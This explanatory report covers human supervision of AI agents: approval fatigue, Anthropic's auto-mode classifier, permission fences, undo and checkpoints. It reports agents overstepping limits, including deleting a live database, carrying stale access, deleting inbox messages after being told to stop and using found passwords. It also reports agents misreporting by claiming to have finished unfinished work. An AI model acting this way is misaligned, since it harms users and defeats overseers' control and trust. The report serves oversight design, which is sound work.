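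Errors can also spread from one system to the next. Suppose the kettle shop's refund agent wrongly records a whole delivery as faulty. The stock agent takes those kettles off sale, and the purchasing agent orders 500 more to replace them. The supplier's agent accepts the order and books a lorry. Every agent after the first acted sensibly on the information it received, so a check on any one of them would find nothing wrong. Stopping the refund agent now would not undo this, because the other systems already treat its mistake as fact. Once the error has reached the supplier, the shop can no longer correct all of it alone. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

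### Why incidents cannot give a rate

Anyone who has read about the deleted database wants to know how likely it is to happen again. The answer would be

rate = number of incidents ÷ number of runs.

News reports cover some of the cases in which agents go beyond their instructions, but give almost no information about the total number of runs. Nobody outside Replit knows how many times its agent worked on a database in 2025 without deleting anything. The news story about the deletion would have been the same if it happened once in 1,000 runs, which would make the product unfit for use, or once in ten million, in which case the agent might have been more careful than most programmers.

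The number of incidents is uncertain. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case on Australian government websites. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes its findings can look worse than one that does neither, so the number of reported incidents is a bad way to rank suppliers.

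When software records every action, including the harmless ones, it is possible to calculate how often agents overstep. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives one such rate. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and the company screened every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. If a task takes 100 actions and the blocks are evenly spread, roughly one task in 470 contains a blocked action.

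This rate still counts blocked actions rather than actions that went beyond what people wanted. It includes harmless actions that the screen stopped by mistake and omits harmful ones that it let through. It also describes one developer's own technical work. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often have no agreed way to measure how frequently single agents fail, so an insurer or a retailer has no general figure to use.

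An organisation can estimate how often its agents depart from what they were asked to do by checking their runs. If it checks n runs and finds no departures, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the chance of a departure in one run. A shop that checks 3,000 refunds and finds no departures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which could still mean nearly 100 departures in 100,000 refunds.

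The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a shared fault can cause many of them. It also assumes that future cases resemble the ones the shop checked, which is no longer true once the work changes. The drinks manufacturer could have checked thousands of cans before the holidays without learning how its system would react to the new labels.

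## Why human supervision weakens as agents act more

Because tests on past cases can miss new kinds of error, many organisations also have a person approve an agent's actions as it works. This protects the organisation only if the person notices the bad actions.

### A day of approvals

Suppose the kettle shop's agent must ask a clerk before it pays a refund, changes an order or writes to a customer. She receives 300 requests in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. A proper check takes three minutes, because the request contains only "Refund £29, order 60213, faulty item" and she has to open the email, photograph and delivery record herself. Checking all 300 properly would take 15 hours.

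Suppose also that one request in 1,500 is harmful, or about one a week. If the clerk approved everything unread, she would be right 99.93% of the time. She might never hear about the harmful requests she approved, but she would see the queue grow whenever she stopped to check. The software company that set out to double its output faced similar pressure, and over time people there reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

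With so few errors, the clerk also gets little practice at recognising one. By the hundredth identical box, she may click out of habit before reading it. Even if she looks, she may fall for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. If the agent reports a cracked lid and the photograph shows an intact one, she may assume the crack is on the other side. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

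Weaker supervision does not always mean more harm. The number of harmful actions that get through is

requests × share that are harmful × (1 − share of those that the person catches).

The table applies this to 1,500 requests a week, with invented figures for an older and a newer agent.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 1 |
| Share the clerk catches | 50% | 10% |
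| Harmful actions that get through | 5 | 0.9 |

The shop is better off with the newer agent, even though its clerk has almost stopped supervising it. But the shop now depends on the agent's error rate staying low. If an update brought back the old rate, nine harmful actions a week would get through until the clerk became more careful again.

### Earlier research on automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial processes, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has two kinds of task, "to monitor" and "to take over", according to a passage quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*. Monitoring is exhausting when almost nothing goes wrong, and taking over is hard for someone who no longer does the work every day. Bainbridge concluded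 that operators of automated systems need more training than before. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites evidence from two professions that people's unaided performance weakens when they routinely use automation.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

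| Measure | Effect of a higher degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | Clearly better |
| Workload while the automation worked | Lower, but the pattern was weaker |
| Performance after the automation failed | Worse |
| Awareness of the situation | Worse |

The losses depend on what the machine takes over. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) summarises the meta-analysis as showing that automation limited to gathering and analysing information typically improves routine work without harming performance after a failure. In the kettle shop, such software would put the order, the photograph and the delivery date on one screen and let the clerk decide. An agent that chooses the refund is much more automated, even if she has to confirm its choice.

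Jamieson and Skraaning examined the meta-analysis's studies of complex workplaces and question whether its method supports such conclusions. The method ranks the degrees of automation within each experiment, ranks the outcomes by whether they differed significantly, and measures how well the two rankings agree. The rankings leave out the size of an effect, so a two-second delay can count as much as a complete loss of control.

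Individual experiments also suggest that people recover less well from failures when automation has been doing more of the work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people supervised simulated air traffic. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, those with less automation resolved it faster. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people benefited most when a machine carried out the task for them, but only in normal conditions. After a failure, people recovered less well if the system had taken over that part of the work.

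These experiments tested whether people could take over a task in progress. A clerk who approves refunds must instead spot bad decisions that the agent presents as good ones.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of approvals. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent shows a prompt before it runs a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for the user to approve or refuse. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

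Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% when Anthropic ran it on the same commands.

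Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who checked every command the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

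Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit could explain the fall, but so could differences between the testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the late prompts may have been less careful.

If attention does fade like this, asking a person more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches that conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, and the reviewer catches 17% of those in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she has to approve every action, she catches

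(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%

of the dangerous ones. If software sends her only 20 requests, and these include 90% of the dangerous actions, she catches 0.9 × 17% = 15%. She does better by seeing a tenth as much, though neither result is good.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the figure describes people at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might read more carefully before letting an agent act on her own project. Some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because they assumed nothing in a test could do harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which usually makes people more careful. The rate in daily work could be higher or lower.

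Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers. The announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked by mistake, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

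### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the planted-command test but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect supervisor would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. A high approval rate is worrying only alongside evidence that people approve harmful requests too, which the test provides.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read them. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how well they spot danger. Plans come less often than permission prompts and explain what the agent intends to do, which gives users something to judge.

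A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages don't show how common such harm is in general, because the comparison included only flagged sessions.

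### Errors that people miss without being tired

Fatigue cannot be the only cause, because people also approve bad actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

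| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreaching requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model handles some actions and passes on the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The person sets rules first ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 67% |

The 67% covers only the requests that people's own rules sent back to them, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures. Still, people with fewer requests to read did not judge them more strictly. In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved nearly half. Most people who set rules chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. People felt about equally in control in all three groups.

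Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 35% let it read their bank transactions. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more time to look at an AI agent's work. The 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, were given a series of programming tasks and an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some faults made the automatic checks fail. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only the basics.

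Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager who asked whether they had checked the work properly would have been reassured. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had caught the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

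A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and visible failures made no difference to detection overall. Detection rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, which is feedback that a clerk approving refunds rarely gets.

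### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents in daily use. Some interactions were in Claude Code, and others came from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

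| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On the autonomy scale described earlier, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience.

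The Decoder was less impressed and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they leave about 91% of turns alone. The rate per turn can also rise without closer supervision. If a new user's turns contain five actions on average and an experienced user's contain ten, then 5% and 9% of turns work out at one interruption per 100 actions and one per 111. (The numbers of actions are invented.)

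The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had presumably left by then. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve each step partly because the default settings require it.

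Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The intervention count doesn't show whether staff watched just as closely and found less to correct, or watched less.

The second part of the study covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls from the text surrounding each one, because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data. In Anthropic's checks, the model was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, though it notes that customers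 may review an agent's work later, which the text given to the model would not show.

A person can also count as involved without supervising effectively, as did all 910 testers who approved a dangerous command. People were involved less often where supervision is harder, in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

Although only 0.8% of calls are irreversible actions, the share of tasks that include one can be much higher, because a task can contain many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 27% of tasks with 40 calls would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, where an agent may take an irreversible action in every case.

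### Decay or a change of method

This evidence could mean that supervision is weakening, as people stop examining requests, then stop receiving them, and eventually only interrupt occasionally. It could also mean that supervision is shifting from approving steps to watching the work and intervening. On that reading, approval was never much use, so people lose little by giving it up and focusing their attention where it matters.

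Both readings predict more automatic approval, so figures on automatic approval cannot show which is right. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, which fits the second reading. But scrutiny also depended on time pressure and trust, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

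Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant independent data in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Some results support a shift in how developers supervise, since 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. Other results fit a decay in supervision better. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If they had only changed their method, one might expect them to make up for the lost scrutiny elsewhere.

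Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. The developers were reporting their own habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible.

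Wu and colleagues also asked why developers intervene.

| Reason for intervening | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

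Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude Code to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous, perhaps because dangerous actions are rare. A rise in interruptions is therefore mainly evidence that people are steering the work. Steering is a real form of control and improves the result, but it does not show that the same people would notice a destructive command.

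Experience with agents might help people notice faults, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic suggests that long-standing users have better instincts for when to step in, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that people who had used AI agents more were better at catching silent faults. Skill at the underlying work did seem to help. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the faults and advanced programmers caught 57%, though each group had only six or seven people.

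An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by planting harmful actions in long agent sessions on people's own projects, using a copy of the data to prevent damage. Researchers would randomly assign people to approve each step or to watch, and record how many of the harmful actions each group stopped in time.

| Measurement | If supervision is decaying | If it is moving to watching |
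|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped before they take effect | Watchers stop fewer than approvers | Watchers stop at least as many |
| When people interrupt | About as often during harmless actions as harmful ones | Mostly when the agent is going wrong |
| Detection after several hours | Falls sharply | Holds up |

If approvers catch only 13.6%, the first row sets a low standard, and watchers could beat it while still missing most of the danger. The researchers would also have to measure attention directly, because a log of clicks and interruptions could make attentive people look idle. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught a silent fault spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking.

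None of the 2026 studies described here ran this comparison. Wu and colleagues propose parts of it for future work, including whether developers who watch the agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely, and whether scrutiny declines as requests pile up in a session. For now, the evidence that people catch few dangerous requests is much stronger than the evidence that watching the agent makes up for the ones they miss.

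*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing the output alone does not reliably catch their errors. But unless an agent has to wait for approval, it has often finished an action by the time a person has read about it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then saw it delete messages from her real inbox and carry on when she told it to stop. Watching works best when mistakes develop slowly and people can undo them, as when a coding agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach. It works less well for a refund agent, because the shop manager sees each payment only after the money has gone.

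## Permissions, checkpoints and reversal

If a shop can't rely on a clerk to notice every bad payment, it can limit which payments the agent can make, delay them for a few hours or prepare to reverse them. These measures keep working when nobody is watching, but they take away some of the freedom that made the agent worth having.

### Limits outside the model

If the payment system itself rejects refunds above £100, the limit no longer depends on the model following its instructions. Safin and Balta call this tool fencing in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). A fence can restrict what a tool can access, such as only orders from the past year, or which values it accepts, such as only refunds up to the price paid. Developers can also withhold a tool altogether, so an agent that only answers questions about refunds never gets the payment tool.

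A fence, such as a cap of £100 per payment, prevents the agent from handling some exceptions. When a £120 coffee machine arrives broken, the agent can collect all the evidence but has to pass the case to a clerk. A fence can also limit the wrong thing. The £100 cap doesn't stop the agent from paying £60 three times for one order, so the developer needs a cap per order as well.

Permissions can remain in place after the task they were granted for has ended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 44 incidents in which an agent's authority spread beyond what its user had granted, and in 28 of them the agent carried old access into new activities. One agent had also taken over an engineer's place in an approval process that required a second person. The process still counted the engineer, who was no longer making the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that software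 keep rechecking permissions and withdraw them automatically, with standing permissions only for routine work that is easy to reverse. An agent whose access expires may stop halfway through a job, but somebody then has to decide whether it still needs the access.

Caps on spending, volume and time limit the damage from mistakes that pass every individual check. Suppose the shop normally refunds £900 a day and its payment system stops refunds at £1,500 a day. If the agent starts approving invalid claims on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the shop can lose at most £6,000 over the four calendar days. But the cap also blocks valid refunds if many customers claim at once, such as after the shop sends out a faulty batch of kettles. Similarly, a cap on running time stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it can also stop one that has nearly finished. These caps also miss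 errors that recur every day but are too small to reach them.

An agent can experiment on a separate copy of the data without affecting the live version. Replit's customers lacked such a copy when its agent deleted a live database. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* let agents write only to an isolated test system, and run rule-based checks before the work goes live. Somebody then has to move the result to the live system, so this suits programming better than customer service, where a customer is waiting for an answer. The separation fails if the agent can find a password for the live system. The copy may also lack unusual cases, such as an order with two partial refunds, so a change that works on the copy can still damage the real records.

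### Delay, undo and stopping

The shop can make a payment easier to cancel by delaying it. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The agent creates a draft or pending record, and a later step makes it final. If the shop queues its refunds until five o'clock, a clerk can cancel any of them before then at no cost, and software can look for patterns that a check on a single refund would miss, such as six payments to one account. Customers wait a few hours longer. If nobody looks at the queue, though, mistaken refunds will still go out, only later.

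*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing an action that has taken effect. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A shop can restore a note on an order this way. It can't recover a refund on its own, because the customer would have to return the money, and it can't recall an email that the customer has read.

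An agent's mistake is also harder to undo once other people have edited the same file, so an undo is most useful soon after the mistake. In small tests, Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo an agent's edits to text files. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text exactly, but it also deleted any changes a colleague had made since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

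Developers also have to prepare for reversal. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool saves what it will need to undo an action before taking it, and keeps a ready-made script for restoring the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the contents. *CoAgent* classes sending external mail and making a payment as impossible to reverse. Research has largely neglected the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back an agent's work in only 27 of 435 publications, and ways to reverse effects on the outside world were even rarer.

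A log doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy, because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. It records what happened and may contain the information needed to reverse an action, but it doesn't reverse the action itself. It helps only if somebody reads it. The payment system rather than the agent should log payments, because agents sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done.

A message telling an agent to stop is one more instruction that the model may not follow. The software around the model can end the loop, and the model can then request nothing more. But payments already in the queue will still go out, and any other agent that has received its instructions will carry on. The shop therefore also has to cancel the queue and withdraw the agent's credentials. It can do this in the payment system even if the agent's own software has stopped responding. Withdrawing access is much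 easier if the agent has its own account, because if it uses a clerk's login, the clerk is locked out too.

Stopping an agent abruptly leaves work half done. The agent may have cancelled an order but not yet refunded the customer, so a clerk has to go through the log and finish or reverse each open case.

### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint makes the agent wait until a person or another system lets it continue. Where the checkpoint is placed determines which mistakes a reviewer can prevent.

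| Checkpoint | Mistakes it can prevent | Cost in autonomy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Any wrong step | The agent waits constantly | The reviewer stops reading |
| The plan | A misunderstood aim or a poor approach | One pause at the start | The agent meets something the plan did not cover, or departs from it |
| Consequential actions only | Severe or permanent harm | A few pauses | Somebody has misjudged which actions are consequential |
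| After the fact | None, though people can correct some and prevent repeats | No pause | The harm is already permanent |

Approving every action is less safe than it looks, because people caught few of the dangerous requests in the tests described earlier. Approving the plan suits long jobs, such as clearing a backlog of 400 complaints, where misreading the policy at the start would spoil all the later work. It adds little for a single refund, where the plan is obvious and the difficulties appear along the way.

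The remaining option is to pause before consequential actions and review a sample afterwards. Its benefit depends on how many actions count as consequential. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of agents at work. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule based on reversibility would have required approval for 1,904 of the agents' 8,761 actions, or about 22%. A simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have required 1,895 approvals. Sorting by reversibility saved no approvals over the simpler rule, although both required far fewer than a checkpoint at every action would. The recordings come from two sets of test tasks and one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sorting by reversibility would probably save more approvals in a business whose agents mostly edit drafts.

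### Sorting the steps of a refund

In an opinion piece for the Financial Express, Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, suggests sorting actions by how much harm an error would do and how easily it could be reversed. A person should authorise actions where an error would be harmful and hard to reverse. If an error would be harmful but easy to reverse, the agent may act within limits, as long as the organisation can detect errors and roll them back. If an error would do little harm but be hard to reverse, the agent needs narrow permissions and a check beforehand. Actions where errors would do little harm and be easy to reverse are the best ones to leave to the agent.

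The kettle shop could apply this as follows.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search orders and open photographs | Small | Nothing to reverse | The agent acts alone, with access only to this customer's records |
| Add a note to the order | Small | Easy | The agent acts alone |
| Email the customer | Usually small | Impossible | Software checks the address and attachments first |
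| Refund up to £100 | Small | Difficult once paid | Software checks the order and the daily limit, then holds the payment until five o'clock |
| Refund more than £100 | Larger | Difficult once paid | A clerk approves |
| Take a kettle off sale | Large if it lasts | Easy | The agent acts and alerts the manager, and the kettle goes back on sale after a day unless she confirms |
| Refuse a refund | Sometimes large for the customer | Easy, if somebody notices | The customer can ask for a person, and a clerk checks a sample |

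A refusal is easy to misclassify because it moves no money and looks harmless to the shop. But the shop rarely corrects a mistaken refusal unless the customer complains.

Arun points out that reversing an action may not repair the harm it did. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund and pays it three weeks later, the customer may already have borrowed money for another kettle. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, deleting the shop's copy of the email doesn't undo the disclosure. Safin and Balta note that reversibility is a property of the action, not of the person who authorised it, so a clerk's approval doesn't make an action easier to reverse.

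People can also disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, on a five-step scale. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. One source of disagreement was whether to count everything an outsider might see. An organisation that sorts its own actions can expect similar disputes and settle many of them by asking who would notice a mistake and how soon.

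### Letting software do the screening

Software can replace the human reviewer at a checkpoint. In the test with planted commands, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked far more of them than people did. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Auto mode screens only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without screening because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without screening, because developers can review those edits in the project's saved history. The classifier, which is a language model, checks most other actions, including commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but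 wrong justification can't influence the decision.

The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
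| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user would have approved, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, and the current rates may be lower.

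In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but counted weak evidence as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier would count this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that left such permission ambiguous.

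A 0.4% rate of false alarms is low but noticeable over a long job. If the agent takes 200 harmless actions of the kind tested, it has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). A mistaken block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval, or the program ends if no user is present. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

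In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Part of that increase follows from the design, since the previous default interrupted the user to ask for approval. Anthropic also says that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain the comparison in its announcement, and people who choose auto mode may have been more productive already. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

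A classifier that reads only the proposed command can also misjudge it, because the same command can do different things in different places. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files before rebuilding a program. Each project defines what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

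The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records the effects. A language model then compares the effects with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper was tested against six other systems, including a version of auto mode running on other companies' models. On 682 programming tasks with hidden dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks that its developers built to hide the harm inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper also wrongly blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

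The second set favours a system that observes effects, because the team wrote it to test that. The method also works only if every effect stays inside the copy, so Caper cuts the network connection while the command runs. The kettle shop couldn't use it to try out a refund, because a bank offers no trial copy of a customer's account.

### When the agent should ask

An agent can also stop of its own accord and ask a question. Safin and Balta call this escalation. Unlike a checkpoint, it comes only when the agent judges that it needs help, so routine cases run without a pause. A question is worth asking if

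chance that the agent's guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the interruption.

Suppose the agent finds two possible orders, and refunding the wrong one would cost the shop £29. If interrupting a clerk costs £1, the agent should ask when its guess has a 10% chance of being wrong (an expected loss of £2.90) but not when the chance is 1% (29p). Before asking, it should look for the answer itself, for instance in the photograph. But the agent has to estimate the chance of error, and models' stated confidence was a poor guide in the consistency tests described earlier.

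An agent that asks too often recreates the approval problem, since a clerk who gets mostly obvious questions may stop reading them. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype that adapts to its user. With a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it skipped the plan review for low-risk work but kept it where security was at stake. The idea is sensible, but a high approval rate can come from inattention, and the agent would then ask fewer questions of the person who reads them least carefully. Requiring the same checks on risky work, whatever the user's approval rate, limits the damage.

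The timing of an agent's question matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the set of tasks where timing mattered most. A missing goal leaves unclear what the agent should deliver, and a missing input leaves unclear which data it should use.

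| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that is unsure of its goal should therefore ask almost immediately, which is also a reason to check its plan before a long job. The paper puts the deadline for questions about inputs at about halfway through the run, but a gain of three percentage points is weak evidence when each figure comes from at most 28 task-and-model combinations. In the paper's programming tasks, supplying a missing rule still helped after 90% of the run, so its summary goes too far in claiming that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

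The researchers then let three models decide whether and when to ask for clarification, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, too late to help much with a missing goal. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task had a detail missing, although the agent could complete some tasks without it. Newer models may time their questions better.

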